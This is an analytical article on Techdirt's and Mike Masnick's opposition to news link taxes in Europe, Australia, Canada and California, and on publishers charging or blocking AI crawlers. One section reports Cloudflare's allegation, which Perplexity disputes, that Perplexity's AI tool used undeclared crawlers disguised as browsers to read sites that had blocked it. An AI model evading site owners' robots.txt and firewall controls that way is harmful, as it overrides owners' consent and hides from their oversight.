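# Techdirt on link taxes, AI scraping and publishers' demands for payment

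## Techdirt, link taxes and how machines read the news

Techdirt is an American news site about technology policy. Mike Masnick started it in 1997 and still edits it. For years the site has opposed what it calls link taxes, laws that make companies such as Google and Meta pay news publishers for linking to their articles. More recently Masnick and other contributors have criticised many of the ways publishers try to charge AI companies for reading those articles or keep them out. Publishers answer that platforms and AI companies make money from reporting they did not pay for.

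### Who writes Techdirt, and who pays for it

Masnick's company, Floor64, manages both Techdirt and the Copia Institute, a think tank he founded, according to Techdirt's description of itself. In a comment on the site around August 2026, Masnick put its archive at 86,000 posts, 53,000 of them his own. An argument attributed to Techdirt is therefore usually Masnick's, but the site has other writers. Karl Bode wrote *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), and Glyn Moody wrote *French Collection Society Wants A Tax On Generative AI*. Techdirt also reposts work by outside writers.

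Masnick has personal interests in these disputes, some of which conflict. He runs a California news business, the kind of outlet that California's proposed link tax was meant to help, but he wrote on Techdirt that his site "would likely be excluded" because it carries no advertising and might not meet the bill's revenue test. He lets AI companies' crawlers read Techdirt so long as they don't take down its servers. He still writes his articles but edits them with AI, first using a commercial tool called Lex and now using one he built. He says he also sits on the board of Bluesky, a social network.

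Readers have long accused Masnick of being in Google's pocket. His nearest thing to a reply is an old comment under Techdirt's *Wait, Weren't Big Newspapers Needed For Credibility?*, where he called the suggestion that he blogs for pay "incredibly wrong" and said that neither he nor the site does public advocacy work. There is little outside evidence on the question. In *Techdirt, which is being sued for libel, accepts $250,000* (2017), midian182 reported that the site had accepted more than $250,000 for reporting on free speech while it was fighting a libel suit. The backers included the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures and the Charles Koch Foundation. Axios' *Koch group, Craigslist founder come to Techdirt's aid* (2017) adds the founder of Craigslist, the site that took much of the newspapers' classified advertising.

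Neither Google nor Meta is among those backers. Techdirt once earned money from Google's advertising system, but it removed the ads after Google flagged its content and readers complained that the ads were slowing their computers. Techdirt said the decision cost it revenue. Techdirt, Floor64 and Copia are not on Google's (2025) list of the groups that get the most money from its American policy team, but the list leaves out smaller recipients, so this doesn't prove much. Other opponents of link taxes are on the list, including the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), both technology trade groups.

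### What happens when a machine reads an article

A link is an address embedded in a web page. When a reader clicks it, their browser requests the article from the publisher's server, so the publisher gets the visit and the chance to show an advertisement or sell a subscription. Search engines and social networks usually display the link with a snippet, which consists of the headline and a few words of text.

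A search engine must read web pages before it can select which ones to link to. It does this with a crawler, a program that automatically fetches pages and stores their contents for a search index, an archive or an AI training dataset. Crawlers now account for half of all internet traffic, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone*.

A site owner can ask specific crawlers to stay away by naming them in a text file called robots.txt. Asking Google to stay away takes two lines, one naming its crawler and one disallowing the whole site, as the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis explains in *The California Journalism Preservation Act* (2024). But a crawler can ignore the file. A paywall does block access, because the server withholds the full text until the reader logs in or pays.

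Masnick's oldest argument against link taxes is that publishers who thought Google's links were theft could use robots.txt to end them in minutes, but instead they hire specialists to get more of them. This shows that publishers prefer free links to no links, but not that free is the right price. A publisher that depends on one dominant search engine would stay in its index on almost any terms, and the laws that supporters favor are aimed at this imbalance. Australia's law, for instance, covers services that the treasurer judges to have significant bargaining power over news businesses.

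AI has made a second distinction important, between bulk crawling and user-directed reading. Masnick drew it in Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* in September 2025. Bulk crawling means fetching pages in great numbers to build an index or a training dataset. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web for over a decade, does this, and both researchers and AI companies use its archives. In user-directed reading, a tool fetches one page because a person has asked about it. Masnick, for example, gives an AI tool his draft and his sources and asks whether the draft treats them fairly, but he found that the tool would not open stories from the New York Times or NBC News. He accepts that some sites will reasonably block bulk crawling, but he objects to blocking user-directed reading, which he compares to blocking the software that reads pages aloud to blind people.

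### Is a link tax a tax, and is it on links?

"Link tax" is critics' name for a law that makes platforms pay publishers for linking to their news or showing snippets of it, though people dispute whether either "link" or "tax" is accurate.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who dislikes these laws as much as Masnick does, calls the term "link tax" a "misnomer" in an analysis of the California bill that Masnick's site republished. Taxes go to the government, which decides how to spend them. Under the bill, platforms would have paid publishers directly, which Goldman thinks is worse because no public body would supervise the money. Jarvis makes the same distinction in a footnote to his paper, which was commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, a group also on Google's list. But he concludes that the name "seems appropriate" because the state would compel the payment and the number of links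 would determine its size. Masnick says the charge is "not a typical tax" but still considers it a tax.

As for the word "link", backers of the Australian and Canadian laws said the laws merely required a negotiation. In Techdirt's *Why Link Taxes Like Canada's C-18 Represent An End*, Masnick asked what the payment would be for, if not for linking. Canadian officials partly conceded this. According to the law professor Michael Geist, they admitted that a platform would have to negotiate payment if a user's post quoted an article and linked to it. European laws mostly concern snippets rather than links.

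Masnick's argument depends less on the route the money takes than the dispute suggests. His central prediction is that taxing links will reduce their number, because taxing something gives you less of it. This holds only if the amount a platform owes depends on showing news and the platform is free to stop showing it. A general levy on digital advertising, such as the one the journalist Lucia Walinchus proposed in The Markup's *Can Taxing Big Tech Save Journalism?* (2022), would give platforms no reason to remove links. Masnick seems to accept the difference, writing, "If you want to tax big tech, tax big tech." The laws that governments passed varied considerably in how easily a platform could stop showing news, and this explains much of what happened next.

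### Germany, Spain and France

Germany was first, with a 2013 law that gave publishers a right to charge for snippets, though legislators never agreed on how long a snippet had to be before it counted. Google responded by showing snippets only for publishers that gave permission for free, and many did. Axel Springer, one of the law's main backers, held out for two weeks before giving in. Its visits from Google Search fell by 40%, those from Google News by 80%, and its total visits by 7%. The European Court of Justice threw out the law in 2019 because Germany had not first submitted it to the European Commission.

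Spain tried to close that loophole by barring publishers from waiving the fee. Google shut Google News in Spain before the law took effect in 2015, and some Spanish aggregators closed too. Jarvis cites research by Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil, who found that daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8.4% to 14.6%, with larger falls at regional papers than at national ones. They found no sign that aggregators had been keeping readers away from the articles. Similarly, when Google dropped Associated Press stories in 2010 and Yahoo kept them, Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found that Google News lost no traffic, while traffic to news sites fell by 28%.

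This is good evidence that links help publishers, and that small publishers need them most. But Masnick overlooks a European case when he says flatly that link taxes "have not worked". The European Union's 2019 copyright directive requires a licence for anything beyond "very short extracts" of recent news. When France adopted it, Google tried the German tactic again, and this time the competition authority ordered it to negotiate. Google agreed to pay 121 French publications $76 million over three years, and the authority later fined it €500 million for bargaining in bad faith. By autumn 2023 Google had agreements with more than 2,600 publishers in 16 European countries. Google News returned to Spain in 2022, after the directive had replaced the compulsory fee with negotiation.

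### Australia

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code became law in February 2021. It lets the treasurer designate a platform, which must then bargain with publishers and, if talks fail, submit to arbitration. The treasurer can choose not to designate a platform that makes voluntary deals, so the law works mostly as a threat. Facebook responded on 17 February by blocking all Australian news, along with some public-information pages. It restored the news six days later, after reaching an agreement with the government. Both Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers.

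The supporters' best evidence is the money the deals brought in. Columbia Journalism Review's *Can Legislation Save Journalism in California?* (2024) puts it at almost $150 million in the first year, and More Perfect Union's *The Fallout of California's Local News Deal With Google* at about US$166 million a year. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation and the Guardian said they had hired journalists with their share. It's hard to tell how other publishers used theirs, because the contracts are secret. Bill Grueskin of Columbia University went to Australia to investigate and could not establish who got how much or whether the money reached newsrooms. Masnick says that smaller Australian publications have been laying off staff and closing faster than before. Even if he is right, newsrooms were also shrinking in countries without a code, so the timing alone doesn't show that Australia's code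 is to blame.

By 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, was cancelling its deals with publishers and pushing news down in its feeds. Australia responded that year by proposing a News Bargaining Incentive. On 28 April 2026 the government published a draft law that would press Meta, Google and TikTok to make commercial deals with news organisations, as O'Rourke reported in *A Journalism Tax Is a New Front in Australia's War* (2026) for the libertarian magazine Reason. Companies that don't would face a charge.

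CCIA's *The Harms of Mandatory Online News Payments* (2026) calls this a "de facto tax on linking to news". That seems wrong, or at least out of date, because the government plans to apply the charge whether or not a platform carries news. Removing links would therefore save a platform nothing. Freezenet, a small Canadian site that opposes all these laws, has a better label in *Australia Pushes for Existence Tax to Cover Up Failed Link Tax*. An existence tax is open to other objections, but it wouldn't obviously reduce linking. Goldman's complaint about the word "tax" would no longer apply either, since the state would collect the charge.

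### Canada

Canada's Online News Act, still widely known as C-18, became law in 2023. A C$595 million government package for journalism in 2019 had failed to stop layoffs and closures, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canada's News Bargaining Code* (2025) recounts. Parliament couldn't force platforms to carry news because Canada guarantees free expression, so Meta was able to remove news from Facebook and Instagram. Google kept carrying news and negotiated a cap of C$100 million a year on its payments.

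For supporters, that C$100 million is the result that counts. Jason Kint, who heads a trade association of digital publishers, argues in *Goals scored* (Kint, 2026) that the law is delivering "dependable support for journalism". The net gain is a good deal smaller than the headline figure, though. Jeff Elgie, whose company Village Media runs profitable local news sites in 25 Canadian communities, did the sums for Jarvis:

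| Print and digital publishers, per year | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Google's payment, after broadcasters take a third | 67 |
| Less earlier Google deals, not renewed | −25 |
| Less Meta's earlier payments, now gone | −25 to −30 |
| Net gain | 12 to 17 |

Some of these inputs are estimates, and broadcasters' share is additional. Still, proponents had hoped for as much as C$375 million. Publishers also lost readers. Jarvis writes that Canadian publishers immediately lost as much as half their traffic, and the public broadcaster CBC reported a fall of 23%. Torontoverse, a start-up, and Eagle Feather News, a leading Aboriginal paper in Saskatchewan, suspended publication. Elgie expected to come out slightly ahead in cash but still said, "keep your damn money and give us the Facebook traffic back."

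The law did not cause all of that damage. Facebook was sending less traffic to news sites everywhere by then, so Canadian publishers would have lost some of it anyway. Job cuts at the CBC, Bell and the Toronto Star's parent company are also poor evidence of the law's effect, since Canadian newsrooms were in trouble before C-18.

Meta, meanwhile, seems to have lost nothing. Two analytics firms found no meaningful drop in use of Facebook or Instagram after the news disappeared. Techdirt's *Link Taxes Backfire* (2024) treats this as refuting a widely quoted estimate that the platforms owe American publishers up to $14 billion a year. It is strong evidence about Meta, but by Jarvis's account Meta's share of that estimate was only $1.9 billion, while Google's was $10 to $12 billion. The Canadian experiment doesn't test Google's share, because Google never left Canada. Jarvis has separate reasons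 for doubting the Google figure, chiefly that it counts a search for Paris hotels as a search for news.

Masnick also disliked Google's deal with Ottawa, which he saw as a threat to the open internet. Freezenet had been an ally, but its *Mike Masnick Calls Google Government Deal a Threat to the Open Internet* disagreed with him on this. It argued that Google had always offered news organisations training and financial help, and that the deal was not so different.

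Three years on, Meta's block remains. Geist (2026) wrote in July that young Canadians had turned to TikTok and YouTube for news after losing it on Facebook and Instagram, and that a new bill restricting children's use of social media would cut them off from those too. According to an automated summary by AllMind AI of an argument by Rod Sims, the former head of Australia's competition regulator, Meta has been pressing the government to let news back without payment. Sims takes the lobbying as a tacit admission that news is worth something to Meta. He may be right, but Meta has so far chosen to go without news rather than pay for it.

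## The California Journalism Preservation Act and the Google deal

In February 2023, Buffy Wicks, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, introduced Assembly Bill 886, a proposed link tax. Associations of the state's news publishers and broadcasters sponsored it. The Media Guild of the West, the union for journalists at the Los Angeles Times and other papers, backed it unanimously, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2023). The Assembly passed the bill, but it stalled in the Senate, and in August 2024 Wicks dropped it in return for a deal with Google.

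### How the 2023 bill would have worked

The May 2023 text of the California Legislature's *California Journalism Preservation Act* (2023) covered platforms that crawl or index news and then display it or direct users to it. It applied only to very large platforms, such as those with 50 million monthly users in the United States.

To qualify for payment, a publisher needed an audience in California, weekly updates, a process for correcting errors, and a quarter of its editorial content on current matters of public interest. It also had to earn $100,000 a year from that content, be a non-profit, or have had an ISSN (the serial number that identifies a periodical) before 2024. Masnick wrote that publications earning less than $100,000 were excluded, but they could still qualify as non-profits or through an ISSN. Goldman's law blog qualified through its ISSN, which he took as proof that the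 definition was too loose.

Each month, a platform would have owed each participating publisher three numbers multiplied together:

*California advertising revenue × the arbitrators' percentage × the publisher's allocation share*

Baseball-style arbitration would have set the percentage. The publishers would jointly submit one offer, the platform would submit another, and a three-member panel would have to pick one without changing it. This would give both sides a reason to avoid extreme offers. In most cases, the panel could not give the platform credit for the readers it sent to publishers.

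To find a publisher's allocation share, the platform would divide the number of pages on which it showed Californians that publisher's news by the number on which it showed them any eligible publisher's news. As Goldman pointed out in *California's Proposed Fix to the Journalism Crisis Is Unconstitutional*, this is a problem because one page can carry several publishers. Suppose three publishers appear on 60, 50 and 30 of 100 pages. Their shares are 60%, 50% and 30%, totaling 140% of the pool. If the platform earned $1 million from California advertising that month and the arbitrators set the pool at 10% of that, it would owe $140,000 rather than $100,000.

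The shares always add up to the average number of eligible publishers per page, which is 1.4 here. If the average were ten, a 10% award would take all of the platform's California advertising revenue. The formula was a bad drafting mistake, but Goldman goes too far in concluding that it "ensures the unprofitability" of carrying news. A platform could offer a lower percentage to allow for the overlap, and the arbitrators could choose that offer.

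Publishers would have had to spend at least 70% of the money on journalists and support staff, but they wouldn't have had to hire anyone new. A newspaper that already spent $1 million on salaries could have put $700,000 of a $1 million payment toward them, then given its owners the $700,000 it saved and the remaining $300,000. Masnick made a similar complaint, and also worried that newsrooms would cover Google's advertising business less critically once their income depended on it.

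The last important part was an anti-retaliation clause. A platform could not respond to a publisher's claim for payment by refusing to index its articles or lowering their ranking, and the publisher could sue if the platform did. This would have stopped Google from insisting on free snippets, which it had done in Germany. Platforms could still enforce their terms of service.

### From linking to "accessing"

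Wicks rewrote much of the bill in June 2024. Under the new text, platforms would pay for "accessing" news sites, which meant acquiring, crawling or indexing their content, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *California Journalism Preservation Act* (2024). A platform could go to arbitration or pay a flat annual fee, though the bill left the amount blank. Publishers would divide the money based on how many journalists they employed, which removed Goldman's overlap problem.

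The new wording was meant to keep federal copyright law from overriding the bill. Copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights, and opponents said a charge for showing publishers' work would create such a right. Wicks and the sponsors answered that access also gives platforms data, facts and material for training AI, and that these go beyond what copyright covers.

A coalition of small publishers and digital organisations told the committee that the bill was still a tax on linking, and CCIA's *CJPA Concerns with June 10 Amendments* (2024) objected that it still had a "must-carry, must-pay" structure. These objections had some merit. A search engine has to crawl pages before it can select links to them, so Google could not have kept its news links and avoided the charge. But the size of the payment no longer depended on how many links Google showed.

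### Masnick's case against the bill

Masnick argues that links already benefit publishers, and that publishers who disagree can refuse them through robots.txt. He says that taxing links will produce fewer of them, and that the largest owners will collect most of the money. He also argues that the anti-retaliation clause will force platforms to carry propaganda.

The results in Spain and Canada support his view that publishers benefit from links, but the bill's supporters reply that publishers have too little bargaining power to refuse them. Google and Meta collect more than half of all digital advertising revenue in the United States. The sponsors also argued that many people read the snippet and never click, and that Google takes too large a cut when it sells advertising on publishers' own sites. Google says that top news publishers keep more than 95% of the revenue from its main advertising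 tool, while the federal government and a group of states, including California, alleged in an antitrust suit that Google takes upwards of 30% of each advertising dollar. If that allegation is true, publishers have a serious grievance, but it concerns the advertising market and would exist even if Google never linked to an article.

The estimate that Google and Facebook owe American publishers up to $14 billion a year comes from *Paying for News*, a November 2023 working paper by Holder, Tabakovic and colleagues, which gave a range of $11.9 billion to $13.9 billion. According to Editor and Publisher, the paper estimated how much of each platform's revenue depends on news and assigned publishers half, a split based on other deals between platforms and publishers. The publishers' half came to 17.5% of Google's search advertising revenue and 6.6% of Facebook's revenue. The Omidyar Network, a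 philanthropic organisation, paid for part of the work.

Doubling those percentages gives the share the researchers attributed to news, about 35% of Google's search advertising revenue and 13% of Facebook's. Google told the Senate committee that people were looking for news in under 2% of searches. News may also make a search engine more useful to people who weren't looking for it, so the two figures measure different things, but 35% is still a lot to attribute to that. The estimate depends just as much on the half-and-half split, because giving publishers a quarter instead would halve the total. Actual bargaining has produced far smaller sums. In Canada, which has about as many people as California, Google agreed to pay around US$70 million a year, though supporters could fairly answer that Canadian publishers were bargaining from weakness too. The estimate suggests that news is worth something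 to Google, which weakens Masnick's suggestion that only publishers gain from links, but it doesn't establish a price.

The platforms' responses supported Masnick's prediction that the bill would lead to fewer links. Meta announced that it would remove news from Facebook and Instagram if the bill passed. In April 2024 Google began a test that removed links to California news sites for a small percentage of users in the state, and it paused new investment in Californian news. Masnick wrote on Techdirt that people should be angry with Wicks rather than Google, because her bill gave Google a reason to act this way.

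His comparison with an ordinary tax is imprecise, though. A cigarette tax rises with every packet sold, but under the 2023 bill the arbitrators' percentage applied to all of a platform's California advertising revenue, whether or not the ads appeared beside news. A platform that showed news on half as many pages would have saved nothing if each page carried as many publishers as before. It could escape the charge only by dropping news completely, as Meta did in Canada. The danger was therefore that one or two companies would block news entirely, which would be worse for a small publisher than a gradual decline.

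Masnick named Rupert Murdoch as the largest beneficiary "by far", citing a Chamber of Progress study that found Murdoch's Fox News and New York Post would do best. The group later told the Senate committee that Fox News would make 643 times as much as small papers in places with little local news. Chamber of Progress is an industry group that was fighting the bill, but Masnick is right that critics should say what is wrong with its numbers. Its finding is plausible for the 2023 text, which favored the outlets Californians saw most, wherever their reporters worked. It is much less plausible for the 2024 text, which counted journalists only if their main job was producing news for Californians. Big Californian newspapers would still have received the most in total, but roughly the same per journalist as everyone else. By Jarvis's count, hedge funds own 18 of the top 25.

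Masnick's fear about propaganda had some support from the people he was worried about. The Daily Caller, a conservative site that Tucker Carlson co-founded, welcomed the bill as a "sledgehammer" against the platforms' power over conservative outlets. The exception for terms of service should have let platforms keep removing material that broke their rules. Masnick replies that any site that lost its ranking would claim retaliation, and that the cost of litigation would make platforms reluctant to act even when they expected to win. That seems right, although "force" is too strong a word. The clause also faced a constitutional problem. Days after the committee's hearing, the Supreme Court said in a case about Florida and Texas laws that platforms' choices about which posts to show can be protected speech.

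This premise is also hard to reconcile with his prediction of fewer links, because platforms could not have removed news if the clause forced them to keep carrying it. If they could have removed all news, they could easily have avoided carrying propaganda. The bill banned refusing to index a publisher "for asserting its rights", and a court would have had to decide whether the ban applied to a platform that blocked every publisher at once.

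### The rival advertising tax

In 2024, state senator Steve Glazer proposed the kind of direct tax on big tech that Masnick had seemed to prefer to a link tax. His bill, SB 1327, would have put a 7.25% tax on the digital advertising of companies with more than $2.5 billion in revenue, and used part of the money to fund tax credits for news organisations. Brandon Silverman, who created the social-media tracking tool CrowdTangle, expected the tax to raise over $500 million a year.

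In Techdirt's *Taxing The Internet To Bail Out Media Won't Solve The Fundamental Problems*, Masnick conceded that this was "potentially marginally better" than a link tax but still opposed it, agreeing with Jarvis that it would tax information and so discourage it. But it would not have taxed links, and plenty of people would welcome less data collection and advertising. Google warned that it would probably stop paying for some of its existing news projects, so the net gain to journalism would have been smaller than the headline sum.

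Masnick's better objection is that politicians would decide which news organisations deserved help. He recalls a California state senator who asked why he should listen to Masnick if Techdirt wouldn't write about the senator's new committee. Masnick feared that newsrooms would have to keep such politicians happy to get funding. SB 1327 proposed credits, and credits that follow fixed rules leave officials less room for favours than grants do.

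### The August 2024 deal

Neither bill became law. Google spent $11 million on lobbying before lawmakers dropped them, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom plans no new journalism funding despite $175 million funding deal*. On 21 August Wicks announced a partnership worth "nearly $250 million" over five years. Reports of the deal gave several different totals, mostly because some left out the AI accelerator or Google's existing grants:

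| August 2024 deal, over five years | $ million |
|---|---|
| State payments into a new journalism fund | 70 |
| Google payments into the same fund | 55 |
| Google's existing newsroom grants, at $10 million a year | 50 |
| Total for journalism | 175 |
| AI accelerator | 62.5 |
| Overall total | 237.5 |

Other reports put Google's share for journalism at about $110 million, not the $105 million given here, which brings the overall total to $242.5 million. Both figures for Google's share overstate its new spending, because they include $50 million in grants it was already making. Its new money for the fund came to $11 million a year, the same as it spent on lobbying and less than a sixth of what it pays in Canada.

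The accelerator was supposed to give organisations money and support to experiment with AI in their work. Journalism was only one of the fields it would cover.

Masnick thought the deal looked like Google paying California not to pass a law. He complained that nobody had explained how the money would reach newsrooms, and he predicted trouble because "these kinds of deals never last". He cited a property developer who dropped a privacy ballot measure after California passed a privacy law, then returned with another measure two years later. Masnick expected legislators to come back to Google in the same way, because the money would never be "enough". Glazer was already calling the sum too small and asking why Meta and Amazon were paying nothing.

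The Media Guild of the West was just as angry, but it had wanted the law to pass. It objected that the deal was opaque, used taxpayers' money, required little of Google and included an AI project that might eliminate journalists' jobs. The California News Publishers Association, which had sponsored the bill, defended the deal as a first step that it hoped to build on. Settling also let publishers avoid the risk of spending years in court and ending up with nothing. Zornetta (2024), in *Analysis of Legal Risks of AB 886*, had warned that the bill could face challenges under the First Amendment and two other parts of the Constitution.

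### What California and Google have paid

The terms lasted nine months. In May 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom, facing a $12 billion deficit, proposed cutting the state's first payment from $30 million to $10 million, CalMatters (2025) reported. A week later Google reduced its own first payment to $10 million, according to LAist. Newsom's next budget proposal, in January 2026, contained no new money. In the Claremont Courier, a local newspaper, Peter Weinberger asked whether the deal had ever been meant to do more than "defuse political pressure". Masnick had made a similar point at the start.

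In July 2026 the state restored part of the money, adding $20 million for two more years, and Google agreed to match it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces $20 million in grant funding matched by Google* (2026). That brings each side's commitment for the first three years to $30 million. The state is well behind the pace needed to reach $70 million in five years, while Google is only slightly behind on its $55 million.

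Newsrooms waited more than two years for the first awards. On 23 November 2026 the program awarded $18.75 million to 214 organisations, an average of about $88,000 each, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms* (2026). More than 60% of the recipients have fewer than ten staff, and they report in over 20 languages between them. The state had not yet published individual amounts because it was still finalising the grant agreements. Masnick predicted that the big owners would profit heavily from the bill, but the fund that replaced it has so far favoured small newsrooms.

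The original plan placed the fund at the journalism school of the University of California, Berkeley, and by May 2025 the State Library was going to run it. It now belongs to the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz). The James B. McClatchy Foundation, a Californian non-profit, handles the state's money and grant selection, and Journalism Funding Partners, which Google chose, handles Google's money. A nine-member advisory board includes the president of the Media Guild of the West and the general counsel of the Los Angeles Times. GO-Biz's *California Civic Media Program* does not mention an AI accelerator, and it is unclear whether anyone ever built one.

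This structure addresses Masnick's complaint about vague distribution better than his complaint about political favours. Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for public support of local journalism, noted that the 2025 law gave the executive branch discretion over the grants. An outside foundation chooses the recipients, which helps, but news organisations that cover the governor still apply to a program in his office. Newsom used the November announcement to attack President Trump's treatment of the press.

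Masnick was right that the deal wouldn't last on its original terms, but so far he has been wrong about who would break it. He expected politicians to ask Google for more money, but the state cut its own payment first, which gave Google a reason to do the same. Wicks later wrote another journalism bill, AB 2222, with Christopher Ward, and it charged the platforms nothing. Newsom signed it in September 2026. It gives qualifying local news organisations tax credits for employing journalists from 2027 to 2031, with extra support for new jobs. Peck (2026), in *California invests in local news*, reports that the credits are projected to be worth more than $200 million over five years, well above what the state and Google together promised the fund in 2024. Newsom has already asked for changes to stop the credits from subsidising hedge funds.

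## Charging and blocking AI crawlers

The 2024 text of California's bill would have made platforms pay for crawling news sites. Within a year of the bill's collapse, Cloudflare was offering publishers a way to charge for crawling without any law. Its network sits between visitors and about a fifth of the web, so it can stop a crawler before it reaches a customer's server. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers from new customers' sites unless the owner chose otherwise. It also began a trial of pay-per-crawl, which charges crawlers a set price for each page they request.

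Masnick responded on Techdirt that September. The idea had intrigued him at first because he had a large archive to charge for. But he came to fear a web where people would have to "pay to click" and only the largest technology companies could afford to read everything.

### How pay-per-crawl works

A site owner decides whether each crawler gets free access, has to pay or gets nothing. The price is the same for every page on the site. An AI company that wants to buy pages registers its crawler with Cloudflare, and the crawler signs each request cryptographically so that nobody else can impersonate it. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes the purchase:

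1. The crawler requests a page.
2. Cloudflare replies with the price and the code 402, "Payment Required", a part of the web's standards that almost nobody had used.
3. The crawler gives up, or repeats the request and agrees to the price. It can save a step by naming a maximum in its first request, and it then pays only the site's price if that is lower.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page and records the charge. It later bills the crawler's operator for all its charges and passes the earnings to the publishers.

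A crawler operator with no Cloudflare billing arrangement can't pay, so charging its crawler has the same effect as blocking it. Unlike a link tax, the system lets both the AI company and the publisher refuse a deal.

### Is one site worth paying for?

Masnick first objects that hardly anyone would earn much. A language model is trained on billions of texts, so he guesses that even his 80,000 articles are worth "not very much". If Techdirt charged one cent a page, an AI company could copy the whole archive for $800.

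This argument is convincing for training, but pay-per-crawl charges for each request, and crawlers return repeatedly. In *Third-party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies*, Waugh (2025) quotes the head of Tollbit, which sells publishers control over AI access, as saying that AI crawlers visited one leading sports site 13 million times in a month. At a cent each, those visits would cost $130,000. The site would not collect that much, because crawlers would make fewer requests if they had to pay, just as Masnick expects platforms to show fewer links. Still, a site with fresh news could earn far more than its share of a training dataset would suggest.

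His second objection is that whoever collects the payments usually benefits most. He trusts Cloudflare more than he would many companies, but he points to a history of corruption among the bodies that collect and distribute copyright fees. The comparison is loose, because those bodies often have to decide how to divide a common pool, while Cloudflare can match each payment to a page. His argument about incentives is stronger. Cloudflare says nearly 80% of leading AI companies are its customers, so it serves both sides of the market, and it gains if publishers believe their pages are valuable.

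Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that nobody has settled how to value content, and that licensing is unlikely to replace all the revenue publishers have lost. They give no total for what crawlers have paid. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit had doubted from the start, in *Cloudflare’s New Economic Model to Address AI Web Scraping*, that adoption was assured, because earlier attempts to make money from content without advertising had struggled.

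### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search engine, of reading sites that had blocked it. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how they investigated customers' complaints in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. They bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to forbid all automated access, and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared crawlers. When they then asked Perplexity about the domains, it gave details of what the pages contained.

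Cloudflare concluded that when Perplexity was blocked, it switched to an undeclared crawler that identified itself as an ordinary browser and made three to six million requests a day. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

Perplexity's spokesman called the accusation a "sales pitch" and said the crawler "isn't even ours", according to CyberScoop. The company's longer reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), argued that Perplexity's tools fetch a page only when a user's question requires it, and neither store the page nor train on it. It also said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, an outside browser service, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it accounted for fewer than 45,000 of BrowserBase's daily requests.

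If that is right, Cloudflare got the scale badly wrong. But it doesn't explain why, in the test, Perplexity's own answers contained details from pages that its crawlers should not have been able to read. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt. Perplexity argued instead that a site willing to show a page to a person should show it to a bot acting for that person. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2025) criticized this argument, pointing out that OpenAI's chatbot does similar work and obeys publishers' instructions.

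Masnick thinks Cloudflare confused bulk crawling with user-directed reading. He is right about Cloudflare's test, in which staff typed questions into Perplexity. But the customers who complained had not confused the two, since they had blocked both PerplexityBot, the crawler for Perplexity's search index, and Perplexity-User, the crawler for users' requests.

Masnick's article also doesn't address Perplexity's hiding its tool's identity from sites. Even if an AI tool is entitled to read any public page, it might still have to identify itself to the site. Perplexity's best precedent is that some of Google's tools ignore robots.txt when a user requests a page, but those tools identify themselves, so a site that objects can block them by other means.

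### Reading one page for one person

Masnick's larger worry is that blocking AI tools sets a precedent for blocking screen readers, the software that blind people use to read web pages. But screen readers are easier to distinguish from AI tools than he suggests. A screen reader works on a page that the reader has opened, so the publisher still gets the visit, while an AI tool often gives the reader an answer without one. The distinction would be less clear if blind readers came to rely on AI tools to read pages, and a blanket rule against automated access could then hurt them.

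Crude defences also hurt people who don't use AI. CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) quotes the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre on the logins, subscription demands and human-verification tests that readers now face as sites defend themselves.

The publishers' best reply is that user-directed reading can hurt them more than training does. According to Waugh, the Financial Times told the House of Lords that most AI developers who use articles to answer live questions send back neither money nor readers. The 13 million crawls of the sports site produced 600 visits, or about one for every 22,000 crawls. That ratio doesn't measure lost readers, because many of the crawls were probably for training rather than to answer someone's question. But someone who gets a match report from a chatbot has little reason to visit the site.

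Masnick's own use is different, because checking his drafts against their sources probably costs the publishers nothing. But a server can't distinguish his request from that of someone who wants a free summary. This makes a charge easier to defend for user-directed reading than for training, because an article that answers today's question is worth more than one text among billions. Masnick draws the line the other way. Cloudflare already imagines people giving an AI agent a budget to spend on pages, so his fear of paying to click is reasonable, even if a few cents for an agent's reading might be a fair price.

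Masnick concedes that blocking training crawlers can be reasonable, but publishers can't easily do this with Google. Most leading AI companies use separate crawlers for search and training, but Weiss and colleagues say that Google uses one crawler for search and AI. By their figures, Google also supplies about 88% of referral traffic, so few publishers can risk blocking it. Cloudflare would profit if Google changed this practice, but the problem is real, and it weakens Masnick's old argument that publishers who dislike Google's terms can leave in minutes.

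It also supports his prediction about who gains from a closed web. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google can reach about twice as much information as its leading AI rivals, because sites that block those rivals still allow Google.

### Crawlers that overload sites or ignore robots.txt

Masnick calls publishers' complaint about unpaid use a "legitimate grievance", especially given how much traffic some crawlers generate on their sites. DataDome, which sells bot protection, counted 178.3 million OpenAI requests to its customers' sites in January 2025. Tori Noble, in a June 2026 article under Techdirt's *scraping* tag, defends automated access but acknowledges that AI bots can slow sites down or take them offline, and that some owners can't afford the upgrades.

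Even if an article adds almost nothing to a model, sending it out millions of times costs the publisher money. Recovering that cost is a justification for crawl charges that Masnick's first objection doesn't apply to. But it would justify only a low price, and it wouldn't justify refusing a person's AI tool when it requests a single page.

Many crawlers ignore robots.txt. CJR recounts that the developer Robb Knight found Perplexity ignoring the file in 2024, and that Wired found it doing the same on sites owned by Wired's parent company. Perplexity then said it respected robots.txt, but a year later it argued that the file shouldn't apply to users' requests.

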